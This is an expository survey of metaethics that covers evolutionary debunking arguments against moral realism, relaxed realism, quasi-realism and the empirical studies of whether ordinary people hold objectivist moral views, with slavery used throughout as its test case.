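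The fixed points are the same everywhere, but a robust realist need not think that every moral question has an answer. Even on slavery, the fixed points settle less than one might expect. A planter could defend slavery with the excuses in the Virginia petitions, without saying that it was fine to harm people simply because of how they looked. Showing what was wrong with those excuses takes history and argument as well as a grasp of concepts.

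That is also why Bengson and colleagues need not say that every defender of slavery was confused about what "wrong" means. They do say something like this about anyone who denies a fixed point, so their theory keeps a small part of the sixth commitment (that whoever disagrees is at fault).

Robust realists most need to replace the second commitment, that we detect moral qualities directly. If wrongness has no effects, it cannot have caused anyone's belief that slavery was wrong, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if such beliefs were often true. Enoch explains the coincidence by arguing that evolution led us to value survival, and that survival really is good. Bengson and colleagues leave moral knowledge to a second book, *Grasping Morality*.

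## From 2006: whether evolution undermines moral knowledge

Refined realists who deny that we simply see wrongness still have to explain how we know about it. Many rely on moral intuitions, meaning the way moral claims strike us when we think about them, and treat these as evidence that can mislead. Since 2006, critics have argued that our intuitions evolved for reasons that had nothing to do with moral truth.

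### Intuitions and how to test them

Michael Huemer defended moral intuitions in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), which Lenman (2019) discusses in *Ethics and Perception*. Huemer starts from a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism: unless we have grounds for doubt, "it is reasonable to assume that things are the way they appear". If you seem to see a glass of water on the table, you may believe that there is one. If your hand then passes through it and a dozen people tell you there is no glass, you have grounds for doubt. Huemer treats moral intuitions the same way. It seems unjust to punish a man for a crime he did not commit, so we may believe that it is, unless we find a reason not to.

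On this view, an intuition is not yet a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks shorter even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people may still seem wrong to a philosopher who has convinced himself that it is right.

The naive realist's second commitment is that acts are always as they strike us. Huemer accepts that our intuitions can be wrong. He also thinks that intuition directly reveals only the most basic moral truths, so nobody could know by intuition alone that the Iraq War was wrong. But he still thinks that a correct intuition makes us directly aware of a moral fact, rather than just giving us a clue to it.

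Lenman replies that calling the awareness direct does not help, since we still have to tell real awareness from what only feels like it. He also points out that a person can trust appearances without being a realist. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist, trusted his senses completely but thought tables and rivers consisted of ideas. Likewise, we could trust the intuition that slavery is wrong and still think its wrongness depends on us. Lenman finds this middle position much more believable about ethics than about rivers, and Huemer's principle does not rule it out.

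Most moral philosophers, realist or not, also use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. You compare your general principles with your judgements about particular cases, and when they conflict you revise whichever you have less reason to keep. Abraham Lincoln reasoned in a similar way in a note from about 1854. He wrote that if a man may enslave another because his own skin is lighter, then the first man he meets with still lighter skin may enslave him. A slaveholder who could not accept that conclusion had to give up the principle or change it. Reflective equilibrium departs further from the second commitment than Huemer does, because it leaves every verdict open to revision, however obvious it seems.

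It also has a weakness, because people can only start from the beliefs they have. Lincoln's slaveholder might have changed his principle to say that nobody may enslave a white man. If most of our starting beliefs are wrong, making them consistent may not bring us any closer to the truth.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists have to regard our starting beliefs as unreliable. Her target is the view that some facts about what is good, right or worth doing hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and judgements about reasons. The argument runs roughly like this:

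1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Either this influence had nothing to do with the independent truth about value, or it did.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, our values are probably mostly mistaken, unless we have been amazingly lucky.
4. If it did, then selection must have favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and a better one is available.
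5. So we should give up the idea that the truth about value is independent of our attitudes.

To support the first premise, Street cites judgements that people make almost everywhere, such as that we have reason to stay alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. Creatures who thought that kindness deserves punishment, or that the danger of a jump is a reason to make it, would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some inclination to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them.

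Street argues that selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that something is called for, and that these in turn shaped our moral opinions. She does not say that genes determine those opinions. If we had evolved like lions, males might often feel called on to kill offspring that were not theirs, and the mothers would not hold it against them. Our considered moral views would presumably have been different too. Street admits that this evolutionary story is partly speculative, and makes her conclusion conditional on its being roughly right.

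Street illustrates the third premise with a boat that sets out for Bermuda but drifts wherever the wind and tides take it, so it could arrive only by luck. A realist may object that people can steer by reasoning about their values. Street replies that we reason about some values by relying on others, and that natural selection influenced those too. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

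The fourth premise concerns what she calls the tracking account, on which our ancestors did better because they noticed truths about value. Her alternative, the adaptive link account, is that certain judgements helped our ancestors because they led to useful behaviour. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. Street thinks her account is better in several ways. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent truths. It is clearer, because it is hard to see why noticing a non-natural truth would help anybody survive. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but a non-natural truth can't physically harm anyone. Her account also explains more, including false judgements. People readily treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. That habit may have helped our ancestors direct their help to relatives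 and to those likely to return it, but a realist can hardly say that we acquired it by noticing that outsiders matter less.

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account against the main objections to it. But robust realists would find the account awkward to accept, since they usually deny that moral facts have any effects.

They might do better to resist the third premise. Natural selection did not obviously favour a Philadelphian who campaigned on behalf of slaves in Jamaica, whom he would never meet and who could do nothing for him. Perhaps we discover moral truths as we discover truths in astrophysics, using general powers of reasoning that evolved for other purposes. Street answers that an ability to detect independent moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and would be no more likely than the eye to have arisen as an accidental by-product.

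The comparison with the eye seems unfair to a realist who needs only ordinary reasoning. The reply about contaminated tools is better. The Philadelphian may have reasoned from the beliefs that pain is bad and that like cases deserve like treatment. If selection produced the first belief only because it was useful, good reasoning would not have made it true. Astrophysicists can test their starting points against what they see through telescopes, whereas moral reasoners can test theirs only against other moral beliefs and the non-moral facts.

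### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce published a different evolutionary argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. If you believe this and then discover that someone slipped you the pill, you should stop being confident, because you would hold the belief whoever had won. The discovery doesn't show that Napoleon lost. Joyce thinks evolution may be like the pill, because we can explain why human beings make moral judgements without supposing that any of them is true.

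Joyce is an error theorist on other grounds, but this argument supports only the conclusion that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Someone who accepted it could not say that slavery was permissible in 1800, because that is also a moral belief. If Joyce's conclusion is right, realism may still be true, but it is of no use to anyone who wants to know what to do. Street wants to keep moral knowledge and thinks we can if we give up realism.

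The pill example shows that a belief's origin can be a good reason to stop trusting it, although it does not prove the belief false. Critics are therefore too hasty when they accuse arguments like these of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from, as they sometimes do. You could recover your belief about Waterloo by reading a history book. The dispute is over whether anything could restore moral beliefs in the same way.

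### Suppose that survival is good

Realists can also try to explain why our values are roughly right without saying that selection tracked moral truth. When two things match, one need not cause the other. A falling barometer does not cause storms, for instance, but low air pressure explains both. Philosophers call explanations of this type third-factor explanations. Enoch gives one in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010):

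1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured creatures whose values helped them to survive.
3. So selection favoured creatures who valued things that promote something good.
4. So it is no coincidence that our values are roughly right.

Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, after Leibniz's theory that God made mind and body correspond without either affecting the other. In Wielenberg's version, according to Cuneo, our mental faculties give us moral rights and also lead us to believe that we have them, so the beliefs are often true even though the rights did not cause them.

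The obvious objection is that Enoch's first step is a moral belief, and moral beliefs are what Street has called into question. A planter could argue in the same way that an orderly plantation is good and that his upbringing taught him to value whatever keeps a plantation orderly, so his values must be roughly right. If anyone can defend his values like this, our being able to do so is little evidence that ours are right.

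Enoch's defenders can reply that we do something similar with eyesight. Scientists explain why sight is reliable by describing light, retinas and how animals that could not see predators were less likely to survive, but they learned all this partly by looking. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, argues that the realist's task is to explain how our moral beliefs could be reliable, not to give new evidence for them. If so, the explanation can fairly use a moral belief. The point remains in dispute, since Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, rejects another philosopher's defence of third-factor replies.

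The comparison with eyesight is helpful but imperfect. Scientists also used their eyes to discover the blind spot and many illusions, and they might have discovered that sight was hopeless. Enoch's explanation runs less risk of failing, because anyone who values survival will accept its first step. It answers the charge that realists must believe in a miracle but gives a doubter no reason to think that survival is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2026 revision, describes this as a general worry that realist replies seem to show only that realism might still be true.

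Enoch's explanation also accounts for little of our moral knowledge. Planters valued survival as much as abolitionists did, so his explanation cannot by itself show how anyone came to be right about slavery. Realists have to add that people reasoned their way to that view from a few roughly correct starting points.

### How much may we take for granted?

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, asks what standard the critics are applying. If they require us to show that our moral beliefs are reliable without using any moral belief, we cannot. But we cannot show that our senses are reliable without using them either. A critic who applied this standard everywhere would end up doubting everything, including the theory of evolution.

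A more reasonable standard is that we should give up a belief when we have good reason to think it mistaken. Suppose a judge at a violin competition learns that he gives higher marks to tall players. He knows that height doesn't improve anyone's playing, so he has good reason to distrust his marks. To find a similar fault in our values, we would have to know something about what is really valuable. If we set aside every evaluative belief, we can't tell whether selection pushed us towards the truth or away from it. If we keep some of them, such as that survival and looking after children are good, then selection seems to have pushed us in a fairly good direction. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova develops this reply into a dilemma for the debunkers.

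Debunkers can answer with Street's comparison to the New York Lottery. You can know that your ticket probably lost without knowing which ticket won. Creatures might hold countless consistent sets of values, and a realist thinks that very few of them are correct, so we should not assume that ours is one of the correct ones.

This answer is powerful if the comparison with a lottery holds, but it may not. We know that every ticket in a lottery has the same small chance of winning, but nobody knows whether every system of values has the same small chance of being correct. It is hard to see how anyone could find out without assuming something about which values are correct. Schechter adds that the same reasoning would count against perception. A creature's senses could work in many ways, and only a few would give it mostly true beliefs. If we set aside everything we have learned through our senses,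 we would have to conclude that they probably mislead us.

Koon (2021) thinks debunking arguments are fairly secure if we accept calibrationism, roughly the view that you should trust a judgement only as much as you have independent reason to expect such judgements to be right. Katzke also argues that debunkers can answer Vavova. Both sides therefore have to defend a general theory of when to trust our minds, and calibrationists have to explain what independent reason we have to trust our eyesight.

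Schechter also thinks that evolution is not essential to the problem. Even someone who had never heard of Darwin could ask a robust realist how we come to have reliable beliefs about facts that have no effects on us and don't depend on us. Street makes a similar point at the end of her paper, writing that the dilemma is not "distinctly Darwinian" and that any good scientific explanation of our values would raise it. Realists therefore need an answer to this wider question even if they find mistakes in her evolutionary story.

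### Could we easily have been wrong?

Clarke-Doane doubts that anything is left to answer. According to Schechter, he argued in 2015 that new information gives us reason to abandon a set of beliefs only if it gives us reason to doubt that they are sensitive or that they are safe. Beliefs are sensitive if they would have been correspondingly different had the truth been different, and safe if we could not easily have had false ones.

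Suppose a clock stopped at noon yesterday and you happen to look at it at noon today. You correctly believe that it is noon. Your belief is not sensitive, because you would have believed the same at ten past twelve. It is not safe either, because you could easily have looked ten minutes later and been wrong.

Many realists think that if torturing children for fun is wrong, it could not have been permissible. Then there is no possible situation in which it is permissible and we still think it wrong, so our belief that it is wrong cannot fail the test for sensitivity. The belief could be unsafe only if we could easily have believed something else. But selection worked strongly against parents who were indifferent to their children's pain, so creatures like us could not easily have thought such torture permissible. The evolutionary story therefore helps the realist show that the belief is safe.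 Clarke-Doane concludes that if the belief is true, it is both sensitive and safe.

Schechter objects that this makes it too easy to defend any belief about what could not have been otherwise. Suppose a machine makes every newborn baby believe that a certain large number is prime. Centuries ago, someone who knew no mathematics chose the number at random and engraved it on the machine. If the number is prime, it could not have failed to be, and nobody now could easily have believed otherwise, so the belief is sensitive and safe. Yet people who discovered the machine would be foolish to keep trusting the belief without doing the calculation.

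That seems a serious objection. Safety and sensitivity may be necessary for knowledge, but having them by luck does not seem to be enough. Schechter also argues that if nothing explains why our moral beliefs are reliable, that is a reason to suspect they are not safe or sensitive.

The defence also works better for some moral beliefs than for others. Hardly anyone could easily have approved of torturing children for fun, but many abolitionists could easily have approved of slavery if they had grown up on plantations. Rosen cannot use the part of the defence about sensitivity, because he thinks the basic moral laws could have been different. On his view, people could still condemn slavery in a world where it was permissible.

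### Do naturalists escape?

Naive realists are highly vulnerable to Street's argument because they say that we detect wrongness directly but cannot explain how we came to have this ability. Robust realists are vulnerable because they hold that moral facts have no effects. Some of them try to weaken the argument by appealing to moral concepts. In 2014 Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggested that a person whose views strayed too far from the moral truth would no longer be thinking about morality. Schechter replies that someone can be very unreliable about morality without straying that far. The planters are a good example, since they plainly had moral opinions.

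Naturalists seem to be in a better position because they can accept that our ancestors tracked moral facts. If goodness consists in what meets human needs, as Boyd thought, people who noticed which habits kept everyone fed and which led to fights were noticing facts about goodness, and it is easy to see why that was useful.

Street answers that the problem comes back when we ask which natural facts are the moral ones. Naturalists such as Sturgeon and Brink think we find out through moral theory, which starts from judgements like "Hitler was depraved". But natural selection influenced those judgements. If goodness consists in meeting human needs, and that fact is independent of our attitudes, a realist has to explain how we could have learned it. Our ancestors may have benefited from noticing who was hungry, but it is much harder to see how they could have benefited from grasping that goodness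 consists in feeding the hungry.

A naturalist can reply that people did not need an evolved sense for the fact that water is H2O either. Their dealings with water fixed what their word referred to, and chemists discovered what it was made of. Boyd can say the same about "good". But this reply leads back to Moral Twin Earth, where two peoples with different values can both speak truly. Street does not count such a view as realist, because it allows no independent fact about which people is right. She also counts Railton's account of a person's good as anti-realist, because it makes what is good for someone depend on what she would want with full information. So naturalists can explain moral knowledge more easily if they let moral facts depend on us, but most of them became realists to avoid that dependence.

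Reliability would also be easy to explain if there were so many moral properties that every consistent moral practice described some of them correctly. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) has revived interest in related questions. In comments from February 2026, Clarke-Doane observes that properties are abundant on Williamson's view, so inquirers want not only to speak truly but also to describe the world in the most natural terms. Even if our moral claims were true of some property, we would still want to know whether it was the right one to care about.

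Relaxed realists, who think that moral truths need no metaphysical backing, may avoid the dilemma as Street originally worded it. But *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that Scanlon's version of their view faces another form of it.

### The badness of pain

Pain looks like the realist's best example, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it and biologists can easily explain why we feel it. Street asks what makes a sensation a pain. Suppose a patient with a broken leg takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation he used to hate. If the sensation still counts as pain, it no longer seems to give him a reason to stop it, though he has other reasons to let his leg heal. If it does not count as pain, then a sensation is a pain only when the person who has it is disposed to want it to stop. In that case, she says, the badness of pain depends on our evaluative attitudes.

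Realists do not have to resist this as strongly as Street thinks. Disliking a sensation is different from having an opinion about whether it is bad, and most realists want moral facts to be independent only of opinions and endorsements. Street's argument shows that anyone who cites pain has to define independence carefully. A harder question for the realist is how we know that one person's pain gives another person a reason to act. Selection gave the planter a strong dislike of his own pain and a much weaker concern for the pain of others on the far side of his fields.

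### Street's alternative

Street thinks realists have the order of explanation backwards. In her view, nothing was valuable before there were living things. Then creatures began to value things, and those that valued their own survival and their young tended to last. What is valuable for a person depends on which of his values would remain after he had tested them against one another and the facts. On this view, which is a form of constructivism, it is unsurprising that our values match the truth about value, because that truth is constructed from them.

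Her view still allows for moral mistakes. If a man believes that he may treat outsiders badly, but would give up that belief after full reflection, he is wrong now. Jefferson is an easy case for her, since he already held principles that condemned what he did. So is Lincoln's slaveholder, if he could find no principle justifying slavery that he could honestly accept.

The difficult case for Street's constructivism is a planter whose values would all still support slaveholding after full reflection. A realist can say that he has missed something. A constructivist of Street's kind can condemn him from her own point of view and help his slaves to escape, but she has to accept that he has made no mistake about his own reasons. Parfit went further and argued that constructivism leads to nihilism, though Katzke thinks constructivism can answer this charge. Street's view gives up less than nihilism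 does, but anyone who rejected Railton's realism because it left a selfish planter with no reason to stop will find the same problem in hers.

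## From 2011: moral truth without metaphysics

Relaxed realists think this planter is mistaken whatever his values are. They agree with robust realists that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes and that no science could discover them. But they deny that these truths require the world to contain anything extra, so they see nothing for Mackie to call strange. The best-known relaxed realists are Ronald Dworkin and Derek Parfit, whose books came out in 2011, and T. M. Scanlon, whose *Being Realistic about Reasons* followed in 2014. Critics often call them quietists, because they refuse to discuss some of the questions that other realists try to answer.

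### Dworkin: scepticism as a moral position

In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) had already attacked what he called external scepticism. Otsuka (1996) explains in a commentary that external sceptics argue from non-evaluative premises that there is no objective moral truth. Mackie was one, since he argued from what the universe is like.

Dworkin thought that nobody can judge morality from outside in this way. If Mackie says that slaveholding in 1800 was not really wrong, he seems to be siding with the planters in a moral dispute, and he needs a moral argument for that. If he says instead that it was wrong but not objectively wrong, Dworkin would ask what "objectively" adds. The natural answer is that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. But that is another moral claim, and an abolitionist can defend it by pointing out that approval does not help the people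 who are enslaved.

In a talk, Carnegie Council's *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin said that we can make sense of scepticism only as a first-order moral position, and that "as such, it is sometimes right". He gave the example of wine. People at Oxford dinners would call one bottle slightly nobler than another, but he did not believe that wine could be noble.

An error theorist has a good reply to Dworkin. An atheist who denies that God forbids work on Sundays doesn't mean that God permits it. Likewise, an error theorist who denies that slavery was wrong can also deny that morality permitted it, in which case he isn't defending slavery. Even if his denial is a moral claim, it doesn't follow that only moral arguments bear on it. For example, a vet can give evidence that no curse ever killed a cow, even though that is a claim about curses.

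### Parfit, Scanlon and the number 17

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit treated moral truths like mathematical ones. A mathematician can prove that there is a prime number between 14 and 18 by checking that only 1 and 17 divide 17, without also finding out whether the universe contains the number 17. Parfit thought that moral truths are irreducible, but that moral properties exist only in a "non-ontological sense". A robust realist thinks that "slavery was wrong" is true because slavery had the property of wrongness. Parfit instead thought we can say that slavery had this property because it is true that slavery was wrong, and that only moral reasoning can show that it is true.

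Scanlon developed the idea further by dividing thought into domains, such as mathematics, science and the study of what people have reason to do. A claim is true if the standards of its own domain support it and it doesn't conflict with another domain. Claims about witches' powers fail this test because they conflict with science, while claims about numbers and reasons pass. Scanlon writes that when we say there are mountains, or numbers of a certain kind, we rely on the standards for claims of that kind: "Nothing more is claimed or required." According to The New York Review of Books, he wants to refute the assumption that some standard from outside morality and mathematics must determine whether wrongness and numbers are real.

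For Scanlon, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something. In *Being Realistic About Reasons*, a review of the book, Russell sets out the structure as R(p, x, c, a), meaning that the fact p is a reason for a person x in circumstances c to do a. For example, the fact that a woman will lose her children is a reason for a planter who is about to sell them to call off the sale. Nothing in physics or biology contradicts this claim. On Scanlon's view, if careful thought about reasons supports it, it is true, and would have been true even if every planter in Virginia had denied it.

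Russell notices an ambiguity in this theory. When Scanlon says that the standards of a domain settle a question, he sometimes seems to mean that they make an answer true and sometimes only that they justify us in believing it. These are different because we can be justified in believing something false. If the standards only justify beliefs, Scanlon still has to say what makes those beliefs true, which is the question he hoped to avoid.

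### Is existence too cheap?

Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*, object that Scanlon's test counts far too many things as existing. Suppose some people develop a consistent way of talking about magical elves, who live in a part of the universe that has no effect on ours. Their claims don't conflict with science, so Scanlon seems committed to saying that the elves exist.

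Scanlon answers that the domain of such entities settles whether they exist, and that the question is whether we have any reason to be concerned with them. Enoch and McPherson reply that this accepts the consequence they were objecting to. They also consider a reading on which a domain counts as genuine only if talking in its terms is useful. On that reading, two and two might not have made four if arithmetic had been useless. They don't expect Scanlon to accept this reading, but they say that without it they can't tell how his view differs from ordinary realism.

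The objection is more serious when the rival domain guides action. Imagine planters who live by "counter-reasons". An act's being legal is a strong counter-reason to do it, and a slave's suffering is never a counter-reason against anything. The planters argue about counter-reasons, correct one another's mistakes and never contradict themselves. By Scanlon's test, it seems true both that they have most reason to free their slaves and that they have most counter-reason to keep them. If a Quaker says that it is bad to follow counter-reasons, the planters can answer that it is counter-bad to follow reasons.

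Scanlon calls this problem illusory. A conclusion about counter-reasons conflicts with one about reasons only if it is really about reasons. So the planters are wrong if they mean that they have no reason to free their slaves, and if they mean something else, they haven't contradicted the Quaker.

That is correct, but Enoch and McPherson were not asking whether the two sides disagree. They want to say that the planters are thinking about the world in the wrong terms, like people who sort things by whether they are green until 2100 and blue afterwards. They compare Scanlon to someone immersed in one novel who meets a reader of another. Each can say what is true in his own story, but neither can say that his story fits reality better. McPherson had already asked, in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, what distinguishes the correct normative system from other sets of standards. Wodak (2016),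 in *Why realists must reject normative quietism*, adds that if quietists are right, we can create reasons "out of thin air".

McGrath argues in *Relax?* (2014) that mathematics may also be a less helpful comparison than relaxed realists suppose. Relaxed realists admit that moral truths have no effects, that nobody can perceive them and that they explain none of our observations. They would worry if someone claimed all this about a physical object, but they think it is no problem in morality, and they often cite mathematics in support. Yet physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe. Paul Horwich thinks this justifies much of our mathematics, and that nobody has established anything comparable for moral beliefs. Justin Clarke-Doane disagrees with Horwich about mathematics, but he doesn't think the comparison helps the realist either.

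### Clarke-Doane: more than one true morality

In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane compared morality with geometry. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to more or less than that in others. Pure mathematicians don't ask which geometry is really true, because each is true of its own kind of space. Clarke-Doane thinks most of mathematics is like this, but he makes an exception for arithmetic, partly because we need definite facts about which theories are consistent. He extends this pluralism to morality, so on his view there are many sets of moral or morality-like truths, all independent of what anyone thinks.

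If he is right, relaxed realists have relied on an atypical part of mathematics. Clarke-Doane (2024) applies the point to Scanlon in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*. Claims about what is good by consequentialist standards and claims about what is good by standards of duty can both be coherent and compatible with science, so both can be true.

In geometry, this leaves only the question of which system is useful. But the surgeon in the Moral Twin Earth example has to act. Suppose he ought to kill one patient to save five. There is also a property Clarke-Doane calls "ought-twin", which works much like "ought" but gives different verdicts, and the surgeon ought-twin not to kill the patient. Like a visitor to Moral Twin Earth, he may know both facts and still have to choose. It doesn't help to say that he ought to do what he ought to do, because he also ought-twin to do what he ought-twin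 to do. Clarke-Doane therefore claims that moral facts don't settle what to do.

Enoch and McPherson think that robust realists can answer by saying that reasons, but not counter-reasons, match the normative structure of reality. Clarke-Doane doubts that this would help the surgeon, and borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourites happen to share a chemical element. That community's word then picks out a more natural property, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste.

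McGrath raised two objections. The first is that facts about what will happen seem to settle what to expect, so it makes sense for a fact to settle a question of this kind. Clarke-Doane replies that "it will rain" doesn't imply "we ought to expect rain", just as other facts about how things are don't imply what we ought to do. The second is that rightness may have no rivals, as some philosophers think consciousness has none. Clarke-Doane answers that we could still ask whether to consult rightness at all. To decide whether to save a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning and that you can reach him, but you don't need to know that saving him would be good.

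This last reply seems weak against Scanlon. For him, the drowning is itself the reason, so a rescuer who jumps in because a child is drowning has responded to that reason and doesn't need to check anything further. The argument from rivals is much harder for him to answer. A relaxed realist can say that asking what to do is the same as asking what one has most reason to do, so no further question remains. But people who follow counter-reasons could say the same about their counter-reasons, and Scanlon's test gives him no way to deny that their answer is true in their own terms.

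Clarke-Doane's position also has a drawback. If choosing between "ought" and "ought-twin" is an act rather than a discovery, then a planter who knows all the facts and chooses the standard that lets him keep his slaves has not overlooked anything.

### Blackburn and Gibbard: earning the word "true"

Clarke-Doane thinks that only non-cognitivists avoid his problem. If judging what one ought to do is deciding what to do, then someone who has made the judgement has no further decision to make. Ayer's version of non-cognitivism forced him to deny that "slavery was wrong" is true. Many later non-cognitivists avoid this drawback by adopting minimalism about truth.

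Minimalists hold that calling a claim true, or calling it a fact, only repeats the claim. Someone who says "it is true that snow is white" is saying only that snow is white. They think there is no further theory of what truth is. On this view, anyone entitled to say "slavery was wrong" may also say that this is true and a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that minimalism complicates the usual division between realists and non-cognitivists, which depends on whether moral claims purport to report facts.

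Minimalism alone does not explain why an expression of disapproval should behave like a statement. Nobody says "It is true that boo to slavery." Simon Blackburn therefore developed quasi-realism, which starts with attitudes and tries to justify saying everything realists say about moral truth. The project includes answering Geach's objection about moral words after "if".

Stance-independence is a good example. Blackburn can say that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. He takes this to express an attitude towards an imagined world. He disapproves of people in that world buying and selling others with a clear conscience, and his disapproval does not depend on their approval.

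Allan Gibbard explains moral judgments as plans instead. To judge that the planter ought to free his slaves is, roughly, to plan to free them if one is ever in his position, with his desires and his debts. Suikkanen counts theories of this kind as naturalist because, like Ayer's theory, they need only ordinary attitudes.

### What still separates them from relaxed realists?

Dworkin and Blackburn both say that claims about the objectivity of morality are themselves moral claims. In *I Can’t Relax! You’re Driving Me Quasi!*, Ingram (2015) says that robust, relaxed and quasi-realists all accept irreducible moral properties that do not depend on our minds. Robust realists take this as a claim about what the world contains, whereas the other two say that we can understand it only as a moral claim. Ingram thinks the robust reading is possible.

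Scanlon denies that he is an expressivist, and Russell reports two of his arguments. The first is that if your moral advice only expresses your plan, I can ask why I should care about your plan. The second is that Gibbard seems able to call a plan mistaken only by the standards of some higher plan, so he has trouble allowing that a person's highest plan might be wrong. This looks like a real difference between them, but Scanlon reduces it by doubting that all our judgements about reasons could be mistaken. He doubts this because he can't see how it could be false that pain is in general to be avoided.

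In 2004, James Dreier made what is probably the best proposal, which is to compare how expressivists and realists explain moral thought rather than what they say about morality. An expressivist explains what it is to think that slavery is wrong by describing an attitude, without mentioning wrongness. A realist thinks that a complete explanation must mention wrongness, because that is what the thought is about.

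This test separates Blackburn from Enoch, but Scanlon is hard to place. He says that moral thoughts are beliefs, and that a rational person generally acts on her beliefs about reasons. He doesn't say that wrongness helps explain how people came to have beliefs about it. If he wants an explanation of those beliefs, Blackburn has one. *Moral Realism – Time To Relax?*, a Cambridge thesis, argues that relaxed realists could meet some of their aims better with expressivist resources, and questions whether their view is distinct from both neighbouring views.

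Scanlon and Blackburn do not seem to disagree about what the world contains, so their clearest remaining difference is over whether the state of mind of someone who condemns slavery is at bottom a belief or an attitude.

### Back to Mackie's complaint

Mackie found moral facts strange partly because they have no place in the world that science describes. Relaxed realists do have an answer to this objection. The number 17 has no place in that world either, and few people think this casts doubt on whether it is prime.

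Scanlon also argues that a rational person is generally moved by what she takes to be a reason, much as a chocolate lover generally wants to eat what she takes to be chocolate. Her rationality explains her motivation, so the fact that something is a reason needs no motivating power of its own.

He explains supervenience by separating pure claims about reasons from mixed ones. "Everyone has a reason not to cause agony" is a pure claim, and it never varies. Combined with the fact that whipping causes agony, it implies the mixed claim that the planter has a reason not to whip his slaves. If two whippings are exactly alike, the same principles give the same results for both. Enoch and McPherson point out that a robust realist can say this too. They add that the pure claim is itself a necessary connection between agony and reasons, which is what seemed puzzling to begin with.

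They make a similar complaint about moral knowledge. Scanlon relies on reflective equilibrium and denies that we need a special faculty for seeing moral facts. But they argue that he still has to explain why our moral beliefs match the truth, and that this is no easier if moral truths have no metaphysical backing. In *Normative realism and ontology*, Scanlon (2017) replied by clarifying his views on domains, supervenience and knowledge.

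Arithmetic does not help explain categorical reasons. The fact that 17 is prime doesn't require anyone to do anything, whereas the woman's grief is supposed to count against selling her children even if the planter wants only money. Mackie doubted that anything could count against an act in this way. Scanlon treats this doubt as another question about what people have reason to do, and thinks it must be weighed against our confidence that her grief counts. Here he declines to discuss the charge of strangeness in Mackie's terms. That is defensible, because Mackie's doubt is not obviously better supported than our judgement about the sale. But a robust realist can appeal to the same judgement, so giving up the metaphysics has not made the planter's reason not to sell easier to believe in.

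## From 2008: what ordinary people and philosophers believe about moral truth

Where Scanlon relies on our confidence about a particular case, other realists appeal to how morality in general seems to people. Philosophers call this the presumptive argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. To ordinary people, morality seems to be a realm of objective truths.
2. If something seems to be so, that is some reason to believe it.
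3. So we have some reason to believe that there are objective moral truths, and anti-realists have to outweigh it.

Brink, Enoch and Huemer have defended versions of this. Pölzler and Wright write in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* that even most anti-realists, including Mackie and Blackburn, have accepted that they start at a disadvantage. This is partly why the debate so often consists of an objection to realism followed by a realist's reply.

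Error theorists need the first premise too, because people who never believed in objective values haven't made the mistake that Mackie accused them of.

### The early studies

In 2008 the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley published an influential test of the premise. They asked people to mark statements, such as that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, as true, false or "an opinion or attitude". Goodwin and Darley took "true" and "false" as signs of objectivism, their word for realism. They then told participants that somebody else strongly disagreed, and asked whether one of the two had to be mistaken. In about 70 per cent of answers, people said yes. Goodwin and Darley concluded that many people regard their ethical beliefs as true independently of anyone's mind.

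But the answers depended heavily on the issue. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues report in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025) that 83 per cent of people gave an objectivist answer about robbery and only 17 per cent did about euthanasia. Individuals were also inconsistent. Pölzler notes that 37 of the 50 people in the first experiment treated some statements as true or false and others as opinions. In a second experiment, which asked whether there could be a correct answer, 65 of 66 people gave mixed replies.

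Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues studied this variation in 2013 and found that 34 of 47 participants were objectivists about some moral issues but not others. In a study they published a year later, all 63 participants varied in this way. Wright's group also let people say which issues they regarded as moral, and large minorities did not include abortion, bank robbery or opening fire on a crowd. Wright thinks the variation is useful because people call a wrong objective when they are least willing to tolerate it, and leave room for discussion about the rest.

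Most of these participants were American. James Beebe and colleagues (2015) therefore put similar questions to people in China, Poland and Ecuador, and found much the same pattern in all three. People were more likely to treat an issue as a matter of objective fact when they held a strong opinion about it, and their answers also varied with how much their society agreed about it.

In 2012, Goodwin and Darley found that telling people that most others agreed about an issue made them more objectivist about it. A realist must hold that agreement does not affect whether slavery was wrong in 1800. But it can be reasonable to treat agreement as a sign that a question has an answer, and one explanation psychologists have offered for the result is that people do this.

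### What the questions left out

The answer options in the early questionnaires did not match the positions they were supposed to separate. Someone who thinks that wrongness depends on what her culture believes can mark "Robbing a bank is wrong" as true, because her culture condemns robbery. The answer "an opinion or attitude" fits Ayer's view better than hers. Goodwin and Darley would have counted her as an objectivist.

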